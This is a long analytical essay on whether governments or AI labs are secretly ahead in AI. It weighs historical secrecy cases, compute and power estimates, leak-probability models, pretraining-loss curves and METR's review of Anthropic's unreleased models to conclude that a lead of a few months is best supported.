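DES also shows how outsiders can be right that an agency is hiding something and wrong about what it is. Many people took the silence about the design of the tables as a sign that the NSA had planted a trap door, a weakness that only it could exploit. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to dispel that notion, since the designers had been hiding a strength. (Critics had a better point about the length of the key. It was short enough that a purpose-built machine found one by brute force within days in 1998.)

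The U-2 spy plane led to stranger beliefs. It began test flights in 1955 and flew above 60,000 feet, while airliners of the time flew at 10,000 to 20,000. Around dusk, its silver wings could catch the sun after the sky below had gone dark, and airline pilots reported fiery objects where they thought no aircraft could fly. Air Force investigators checked some of these reports against the CIA's flight logs, then gave the public other explanations, such as ice crystals. A CIA historian, Gerald Haines, wrote in 1997 that officials from the project attributed more than half of the UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s to such flights. That share rests on their recollections, and UFO researchers dispute it, but some witnesses did mistake a secret aircraft for something far more exotic.

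In the 1980s the military went further and made up stories. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that an Air Force colonel had given doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a test site in Nevada. The colonel, by then retired, told Pentagon investigators in 2023 that he had done so on orders, to draw attention away from the F-117. The newspaper also reported that for decades, as an initiation ritual, the Air Force briefed officers who joined some of its most secret programmes on a project called Yankee Blue, which supposedly studied an alien craft, and ordered them never to speak of it. Many never found out that it was a hoax. The Pentagon told the Air Force to stop the practice in 2023.

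This weakens the kind of testimony that claims of secret AI often depend on. The veteran and the officers in The AI Philosopher's essay, who say the military is years ahead, may be sincere. So were the officers who believed in Yankee Blue, and they had high clearances and an official briefing. A soldier's secondhand account is evidence of what people in the military believe, but much weaker evidence of what the military has.

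### What kept those secrets, and whether AI has it

Ellis, Cocks and Williamson needed only pencils and time, and IBM's team had about ten named members plus consultants. Few people had to keep quiet, and the work cost so little that nobody had to justify a budget. There was also hardly any academic research on ciphers before the late 1970s, so an agency that hired good mathematicians could stay ahead of outside researchers.

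The F-117 needed thousands of people and billions of dollars, so small size can't fully explain how such projects stay secret. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, spent billions of dollars a year for three decades before the government admitted in 1992 that it existed. A determined government can hide something enormous, as believers say. But these projects had no civilian counterpart. The government was the only customer, so it could control the suppliers and their staff.

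*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes AI development as mostly private, unlike nuclear weapons and space exploration, where the state took the lead. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, made a similar contrast in a 2025 interview. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, he said that the Defense Department had funded the early internet, microprocessors, GPS and space technology, but not AI. To hold a secret lead in AI, a government would therefore have to beat companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on the same problem and hire from the same small pool of researchers.

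### The computing a hidden model would need

The size of a training run gives a rough check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had taken about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP), the most for any model whose training it had estimated. Suppose an agency wanted ten times that, and wanted it in 100 days, a normal length for a large run. The number of chips is the total work divided by what one chip can do in that time:

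$$\text{chips} = \frac{5 \times 10^{27}}{3.5 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 1.65 \text{ million}$$

The first number in the denominator is the useful speed of an Nvidia H100, about a third of its peak. The H100 was the standard chip of 2023 and 2024. The second number is the number of seconds in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would need about 2.3 gigawatts, or the output of two large nuclear reactors.

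Newer chips make such a system easier to hide, as does taking longer to train it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast as the previous generation in the same number format and need perhaps 2.1 kilowatts each.

| Chip | Length of run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100 days | 1.65 million | 2.3 GW |
| H100 | One year | 450,000 | 0.63 GW |
| Blackwell | 100 days | 660,000 | 1.4 GW |
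| Blackwell | One year | 180,000 | 0.38 GW |

In 2025 the largest known AI cluster was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with about 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts. Epoch projected late that year that several company sites would pass one gigawatt during 2026. The best-known government sites are far smaller. The NSA's data centre in Utah has a capacity of about 65 megawatts, so even the least demanding row in the table would take about six sites of that size. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in known AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The biggest publicly owned machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of the computing power of Colossus. Their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's total computing power in AI clusters and would not include a secret machine.

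A president could probably find the money for 180,000 Blackwells, which would cost about $7 billion at $40,000 each. Hiding the purchase of the 1.65 million H100s in the intelligence budget would be very hard, because at roughly $30,000 each they would cost $50 billion, excluding buildings. Total US intelligence spending was about $106 billion in 2024, and the NSA's share was $10.8 billion in 2013, the last year for which a leaked budget gives the figure.

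Ten times the computation isn't a very large lead. GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3, and most people who say that the government is "years ahead" mean a jump at least that large. Training a model with 70 times the computation of Grok 4 over a whole year would take about 1.3 million Blackwell chips and 2.7 gigawatts of power, and cost about $50 billion. The same lead today would take even more, because companies have trained new models since Grok 4. These figures also leave out the experiments that come before a final training run, which take up much of the computing at AI companies.

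So the physical argument is much stronger against a hidden system a whole generation ahead than against a modestly better one. It also assumes that the agency's methods are about as efficient as everyone else's.

### What such a project would leave behind

The first trace of a hidden system would be its chip purchases. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold about 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China, so the 1.65 million in the example would be some 40% of them. He also said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells, but he counted each as two because it contains two processors, so the number of chips was 3 million. The 1.3 million needed for a generation's lead would be more than 40% of those. A buyer of that size would stand out in Nvidia's accounts, and the cloud companies that had gone without chips would want to know why. The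 180,000 in the smallest example would be 6% of Blackwell shipments, which an agency might hide by spreading the purchases across contractors.

Electricity use is harder to hide. A gigawatt site needs a grid connection or its own turbines, and either requires a permit. Epoch tracks private data centres using these permits and satellite images. It estimates their power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. Satellites can also photograph the roofs of military bases that are closed to visitors.

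Missing researchers can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He reasoned that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. He was right, and Soviet spies had already reported as much. Silence is a less useful clue in AI today, because companies have also stopped publishing many of their methods for commercial reasons, and a researcher who stops publishing usually works at a company such as OpenAI. But former colleagues and recruiters keep track of leading specialists, and would notice if a few hundred of them left the companies and turned up nowhere else.

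A good objection to this is that advanced AI would be easier to hide than nuclear weapons. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on what advanced AI would mean for the US military, notes that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures. Advanced AI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of places. An agency could rent part of an ordinary data center instead of building a suspicious site, and from the outside its training run would look like any other customer's. This gets easier as the world's supply of chips grows. However, the cloud company's staff, not all of whom would work for the agency, would know that someone was running an unusually large job.

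So far, the existence of classified AI computing has been quite public. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies would run AI computing for US intelligence in data centres accredited for secret material. In April, The Information's *Google & the Pentagon Discuss an AI Deal* (2026) reported that Google was in talks about classified use of its Gemini models, weeks before the Pentagon announced its agreements. Suppliers have a reason to publicise such work because they want to impress shareholders. These cases can't rule out programmes that have stayed secret, but it is hard to see why the government would let companies advertise the modest part of its AI programme while hiding a vastly bigger one from the same suppliers.

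China can order its companies to cooperate and keep quiet, and its utilities don't answer to a free press, but it has fewer chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a US official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Other estimates were several times higher, and China also has smuggled Nvidia chips. Even so, a secret Chinese project on the scale of these examples would have had to take chips from the companies that were visibly competing with American ones.

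### How long people keep secrets

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on the familiar argument that somebody would have talked. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he supposed that each of $N$ people who know a secret has the same small chance $p$ of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is then $1-(1-p)^N$. He treated this as a constant rate, so the probability that the secret is out after $t$ years is

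$$L(t) = 1 - e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

Grimes estimated $p$ from three real secrets: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed, the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For PRISM, he used 30,000 people and six years, and assumed the secret had an even chance of lasting that long. This gives $p \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}$, or four leaks a year for every million people who know the secret. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a value 60 times higher. He used the lowest figure, which favours the conspirators, and still found that a faked moon landing with 411,000 participants would very probably have been exposed within four years.

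Applied to a secret AI project that has run for five years, his formula gives the following chances that it would have leaked.

| People who know | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 99% |

The model's result depends almost entirely on which leak rate is assumed. With 5,000 people, a plausible number for a serious attempt, its predictions range from the secret probably being kept to almost certainly being exposed. People who cite Grimes as evidence against secret government AI usually quote his results for the moon landing and don't mention this range.

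The three cases are also poor data. Grimes could only use secrets that came out, so the sample contains none of the best-kept ones and his rates may be too high. Tuskegee was hardly a secret, since the doctors published results in medical journals for decades before a newspaper story caused outrage in 1972. The model also gives everyone the same chance of leaking, although an agency lets most staff see only a fragment of a secret. It doesn't distinguish leaks that people believe from leaks that they don't. A former AT&T technician revealed in 2006 that the NSA was tapping internet traffic, seven years before Snowden. In the first printed version of the paper, the cumulative chance of exposure could fall over time as conspirators died, which is impossible, and the journal published a correction.

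Bletchley Park, where the British broke German codes, is the usual counterexample. About 9,000 people worked there at its peak, and their work stayed largely secret for 29 years after the war. Grimes's lowest leak rate gives this about a one in three chance, so Bletchley doesn't refute his model, but his highest rate makes it practically impossible.

Past leaks are more persuasive than the formula. The files Snowden leaked in 2013, the CIA hacking tools exposed in 2017 and the documents an Air National Guardsman posted to a chat group in 2022 and 2023 came from different agencies. They revealed programmes, budgets and assessments of allies, but the press reported nothing in them about a large AI model ahead of the companies' own. Most of this material predates the current boom, so it is mainly evidence against the claim that the government was decades ahead all along, and is of little use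 in judging whether a secret project began in 2024.

### Why missing traces can't count in favour

Finding no trace of a hidden system lowers the probability that it exists, although believers often reply that the lack of evidence shows how well the secret is kept. Let $d$ be the probability that outsiders would have noticed a trace by now if the system exists, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, finding no trace multiplies the odds of a hidden system by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. This fraction is below one because something is a trace only if a hidden system makes it more likely, so $d$ is larger than $f$. How far the probability falls depends on how hard the system would be to hide. As an invented example, suppose someone starts at 5%, with $f = 0.1$. If the claim is about a giant project that would have been noticed with probability 0.8, finding no trace lowers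 the 5% to about 1.2%. If it is about a small tool that would have been noticed with probability 0.12, the 5% falls only to 4.9%.

The believer can insist that the project is perfectly hidden, which makes $d$ equal to $f$. Silence then neither weakens nor supports the theory. But most large projects aren't perfectly hidden, so this version is less likely to begin with. Suppose that of the initial 5%, 4.5 points belong to projects with ordinary security and half a point to perfectly hidden ones. After the silence, the first group falls to about 1.0% and the second stays at about 0.5%. The total drops to about 1.6%, but the perfectly hidden projects' share of it rises from a tenth to a third. This may be why the theory seems to its supporters to survive every test, since silence has mostly ruled out the versions that a search could find and left the ones that no search could.

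Flyorov's inference is consistent with this rule. His evidence was that papers had stopped appearing, which a secret bomb project made more likely. A recent American case is more ambiguous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, used to publish findings. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter in which the senator asked about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop. If the reports are right, the silence gives some information because CAISI used to publish. But CAISI tests models that companies have built, and an administration might prefer silence for political or security reasons, so the silence is weak evidence about whether the government has a stronger system of its own.

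### What officials have said

Buchanan's testimony is the most useful because he worked on AI policy in the White House until January 2025. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that his team had laid foundations for something that "was not going to arrive during our time in office", as quoted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a forum discussion of the interview. Despite the title, he was forecasting systems that companies would build. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2025), he said that in 2021 the importance of computing power to AI was still a hypothesis that he believed but couldn't prove to anyone. If an agency had already trained a much stronger model, the government would have had that proof.

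He could have been lying, or somebody could have kept the project from him. Former officials can't discuss classified programmes, and a denial would do them little harm. But he had no obvious need to volunteer that the government had fallen behind, which is embarrassing for a White House adviser to admit. His account also stops in January 2025.

Later officials sound like customers of AI companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models". An agency with a stronger system might still want to examine everyone else's, because part of its job is to learn what attackers could do with them, so the remark is weaker evidence against a hidden system than it seems. Two months earlier, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed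 limits, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. That is stronger evidence, because it shows that the agency was using a company's model for its work and could lose it in a political dispute.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on the rivalry with China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. The commission's members may not know every secret, but they evidently didn't think the government had already acquired AGI.

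Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, speaks about keeping a lead that the United States already has. He told CNBC in October 2026 that the country must "stay on the cutting edge", according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in one of the company's offices, and Clayton said the incident showed how far others would go to catch up with American AI.

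Clayton also runs the Super Intelligence Force, a name that sounds like an admission to people who already suspect a hidden system. The name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told the executive branch to replace the words "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its own usage. *Donald Trump and World Economic Forum are externalizing the Superintelligence (SI)*, a blog post by Nordangård, quotes the order and itself presents the change as part of a hidden agenda. Under the order, an American official who mentions the government's super intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot.

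### What a government could plausibly be hiding

Early access is the best-supported possibility, because the government has acknowledged it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of unreleased AI models, some of which never came out, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Some officials have therefore used better AI than the public has, and their lead depends on how long companies wait to release a model. The government may also know more than the public about what those models can do. A June 2026 executive order told the NSA to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers can't opt out of it and may not learn the results.

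Agencies may also have versions of company models with fewer restrictions. Commercial models refuse many requests about hacking or weapons that an agency's version could answer. On those tasks, the agency's version might seem far more capable even if the two models were equally intelligent. An officer who saw it find a flaw in a foreign network, then saw the public model refuse to try, could sincerely report that the military's AI was far better.

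Specialised systems are likely too, and they cost little. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) describes a product that lets agencies adapt models to their own data inside classified networks with no outside connection. This is a vendor's announcement and shows only that the tools are on sale. But agencies have decades of intercepted signals, satellite images and records of their own operations, which no company can buy. A model trained on this data could be the best in the world at recognising a particular submarine and still be useless at writing an essay, and nobody outside would have anything to compare it with.

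An advance in method is the possibility closest to the GCHQ case, and the hardest to detect from physical traces. Epoch has estimated that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models by about a factor of three each year. An agency two years ahead in methods could therefore match a company's model with roughly a tenth of the chips. For the smallest example in the table, that means 18,000 Blackwells and less than 40 megawatts, which would fit inside the NSA's data centre in Utah. A small team could keep such an advance secret for years, and neither Nvidia's accounts nor satellite images would reveal it.

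This idea is weak because a government would face much more competition than Ellis did. He was working on a problem that almost nobody outside government had thought about, while thousands of well-paid researchers are now looking for ways to train models more cheaply, with far more computing power for experiments than any agency is known to have. A secret method might exist, but all of those researchers would have to have missed it, and the government's advantage would last only until one of them found it.

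## Measurements of how far unreleased models are ahead

Outsiders can't detect a lead of a few months, the kind a company is most likely to have, by searching for chips and power stations. They need scores for the hidden models. They got some between 5 November and 4 December 2026, when METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of their models' progress over the years. Readers have to convert a difference between scores into months themselves, and the result depends heavily on how fast they think AI is improving.

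### What pretraining loss measures

To score a pretrained model, developers take text that they kept out of the training data. They check how much probability the model, going by the tokens before, gave to each token that really came next. The loss is the average penalty per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position $i$. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is $e^L$, so log-perplexity, the term OpenAI prefers, is equal to the loss.

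OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on 22 November, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, reversing the formula shows that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the third model gave it 47%.

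A small difference in loss can sound trivial or enormous depending on the unit. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.73 could compress the test text into a file about 4% smaller. It would also give the exact wording of a 1,000-token passage a probability about ten trillion times higher, because the small gains on each token multiply. Neither figure shows what new abilities the model has. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that GPT-4's reasoning or the later mathematics would appear at the scores where they did. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

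Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokeniser splits a file into 250 tokens and its model's average loss is 0.8 per token. Another company's tokeniser splits the same file into 200 longer tokens and its model's average loss is 1.0. The second model looks a quarter worse, but both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the file equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, suggested reporting the loss per byte of text instead, as thezvi records.

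The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI tests on its own code, so a model trained on more code could improve on the test without improving at much else. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test text, with permission, on a model with the same tokeniser. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman described as in the same ballpark as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

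### What the loss curve would have missed

Loss does not reflect the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can make the model much more capable without changing its base model's loss.

The clearest evidence is the loss curve that Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic computes its own version, called AECI. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 gives his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI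 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A loss curve would not have revealed OpenAI's progress during the ten months it said nothing about o1, because o1's base model was no better at predicting text than GPT-4o's. A company with a new way of doing RL could have a large lead today and publish an accurate loss curve that doesn't show it. Loss can also make a model look more advanced than it is. On loss alone, GPT-4.5 looks more advanced than o3, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index.

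Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, under a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and many took far less. By the arithmetic used above for a secret government project, a run of that size would need about 13,000 Blackwell chips for 100 days. A rich agency could hide that many, so a search for chips would probably miss the secret training of a similar model. The agency would still need Anthropic's methods and the chips to run the experiments that produced them.

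### Turning OpenAI's curve into months

METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the models on OpenAI's chart, leaving out the internal one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With 13 models in all, the steeper line depends on a handful of points.

Pachocki's post allows a rough estimate of the internal model's score. He expected further transformative abilities "as we enter" the range from 0.68 to 0.70, which suggests that no OpenAI model was there yet. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, guesses from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2, or an internal model built on the same pretraining run, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If so, GPT-6.2 scored about 0.76. thezvi says there is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model, which would then score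 between 0.76 and 0.70. If its score were halfway between those values, the gap would be 0.03.

Dividing the gap by the yearly fall gives the lead in time:

$$\frac{0.03}{0.156} \approx 0.19 \text{ years} \approx 2.3 \text{ months} \qquad \frac{0.03}{0.022} \approx 1.4 \text{ years} \approx 16 \text{ months}$$

The same gap is therefore two months on the new trend and well over a year on the old one. The average rate over the whole period is between the two. The loss fell by 0.23 from GPT-3.5 at the end of 2022 to the mathematics model in about September 2026, or about 0.06 a year.

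| Gap in loss | At the 2026 pace | At the average pace | At the 2022–2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 weeks | 2 months | 5 months |
| 0.03 | 2.3 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| 0.06 | 4.6 months | 12 months | 33 months |

The current pace of improvement, as long as it lasts, gives the better estimate of how long the public will wait for a model as good as the unreleased one. The right-hand column shows how long the same improvement would have taken a few years ago. One person could therefore say that OpenAI is two months ahead, and another that it is more than a year ahead, from the same point on the same chart.

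Another estimate uses published numbers and doesn't depend on the internal model's position. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 0.82, as Suleyman's comparison implies, the mathematics model was about 0.06 ahead of it, or between four and five months at the 2026 pace. The lead over the best model on sale in September was probably smaller, since GPT-6 Astra had come out by then and presumably scored between the two.

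The conversion assumes that every 0.01 drop in loss represents the same amount of progress, which may not be true. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows how high it is. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.73 would remove 19% of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.3, the same step would remove only 7%. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He warns that progress will appear to slow near the floor even if the small remaining gains bring large increases in ability. In that case, a gap that looks like two months could matter more than two months of progress did in the past.

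### What METR found inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for internal models, data on the efficiency of pretraining and RL, the computation used for training, headcount, and the amount that staff spent on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic refused a request because it considered the information too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's essay.

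METR used AECI to put unreleased and public models on one scale. METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. The data also include an unreleased model from 2022, so Anthropic was keeping models to itself before or around the time ChatGPT made the industry famous.

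METR estimated that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

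Including the newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published in a system card, its technical report on a released model. As thezvi explains, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old speed. The internal models kept improving at the faster rate, which makes that argument harder to defend.

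The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

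METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, parts of which Anthropic redacted. In one passage, a researcher at Anthropic gives a favoured explanation for the speed-up, but the public can read only that it is a "non-AI factor". METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, which is a reason not to assume that the redacted pages contain something much more alarming than the conclusion. However, thezvi reads the report as implying a stronger case than METR was allowed to make.

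### An estimate of three weeks

The most precise public estimate of a hidden lead comes from a forum comment. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's graph and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models. The scores in these pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. METR's current trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year, so the difference is worth

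$$\frac{1.6}{29} \approx 0.055 \text{ years} \approx 20 \text{ days}$$

or about three weeks. At the pace before October 2025, which was about 15 points a year, it would be between five and six weeks.

The data don't show that Anthropic's secret models are three weeks ahead, and dprkay did not claim that they do, though someone who wanted to play down hidden AI could quote the estimate that way. The comment suggests that each pair consists of two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison shows how much difference the work after pretraining made, and has little to do with how far Anthropic's best model is ahead of public models. The estimate leaves out the best candidate for a real lead, Model 4, which is the newest and which dprkay guesses belongs to the Mythos family because it scored so well.

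The difference is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is almost seven points, or nearly three months of progress at Anthropic's current pace. The scores of two versions of one model probably share some errors, so the difference between them may be more reliable than either score. Even so, a gap of 1.6 points is too small to show whether the lead is three weeks or zero.

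A more basic problem is that a score gap doesn't measure how long a company has kept a model secret. Model 2 finished training in July, and METR still listed it as unreleased in November, so Anthropic had held it for about four months. If a public model of similar strength was available for most of that time, Anthropic had almost no lead even though its model was secret.

### Ordinary catch-up

The conversions depend on the new, faster trends, and several people doubt that those trends mean what METR's graphs suggest. gw argues that the sudden bend in OpenAI's curve has a mundane explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then produced a model known as Spud around March 2026, which is where the curve bends. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders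 usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had enough time to fix its problems, apply the ideas it had saved up and use idle computing power. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR should have discussed it.

Pachocki partly agrees. In a footnote, he attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. As thezvi points out, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 was tiny for models almost three years apart, which is what we would expect from a long failure to scale up.

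If gw is right, the fast trend will not last once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The average pace would then be a better guide than the 2026 pace, and a gap of 0.03 would represent about six months instead of two. Catch-up therefore makes a runaway acceleration less likely, but it also makes the hidden model's lead look longer. People who hope that catch-up will make the whole story less dramatic tend to overlook this second effect.

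nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page that the blogger still adds to, makes a similar argument about Anthropic. The frontier of ECI sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost all of that was OpenAI's doing. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also doubled. The industry has not doubled its speed twice. Each company may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale RL, and Anthropic may simply have had it a year later.

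When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as would be expected if OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025. METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also agreed that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. But it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The 80% figure is subjective, and outsiders cannot check it. Later scores should help, because a one-time gain would leave Anthropic on a straight line, while AI that speeds up its own development should make the line keep getting steeper.

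### Flaws in the yardsticks

Some of the acceleration may come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokeniser cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they are. That would flatten the curve before 2026 and exaggerate how sharply it bends, but it would not affect the gap between two recent models that share a tokeniser.

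ECI has a different weakness, which is that the size of a point depends on the benchmarks included and the statistical model that combines them. As dprkay notes, people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind. The 2024 acceleration is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures, and one of them, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on.

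High scores also overstate how useful a model is in real work. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, summarises a March 2026 test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that models solve by changing existing software. About half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. A model that is a few points ahead on ECI may therefore be less far ahead in practice. But released models have the same weakness, so a hidden model that fixed it would be further ahead than its score implied. The test doesn't show which is more likely.

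Employees' impressions are an even worse guide to how far ahead an unreleased model is. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. A researcher can write code in a tenth of the time and still wait weeks for a training run, so anyone who heard the figure from a friend at Anthropic and took it as a measure of the model's lead would be badly misled.

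The scores can understate a company's lead, because a company can run the same model with more computation than its customers do, and curves for base models cannot capture this advantage. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, puts the difference in computation at roughly 10,000 times, but he gives no source, and the figure looks like an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a measurement.

### Weeks, months or years

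The evidence best supports a lead of a few months. The gap in loss between the OpenAI model that did the mathematics and a model from earlier in the year equals four or five months of progress at the 2026 pace. If the internal model on the chart lies where Pachocki's remarks suggest, its lead over GPT-6.2 is less than five months at that pace and less than a year at the average pace. Anthropic had held Model 2 for about four months by the time METR reported. These figures are close to the America First Policy Institute's estimate of two months for early 2026 and Kokotajlo's estimate of three to nine months. An estimate of weeks would depend on treating noise as a measurement.

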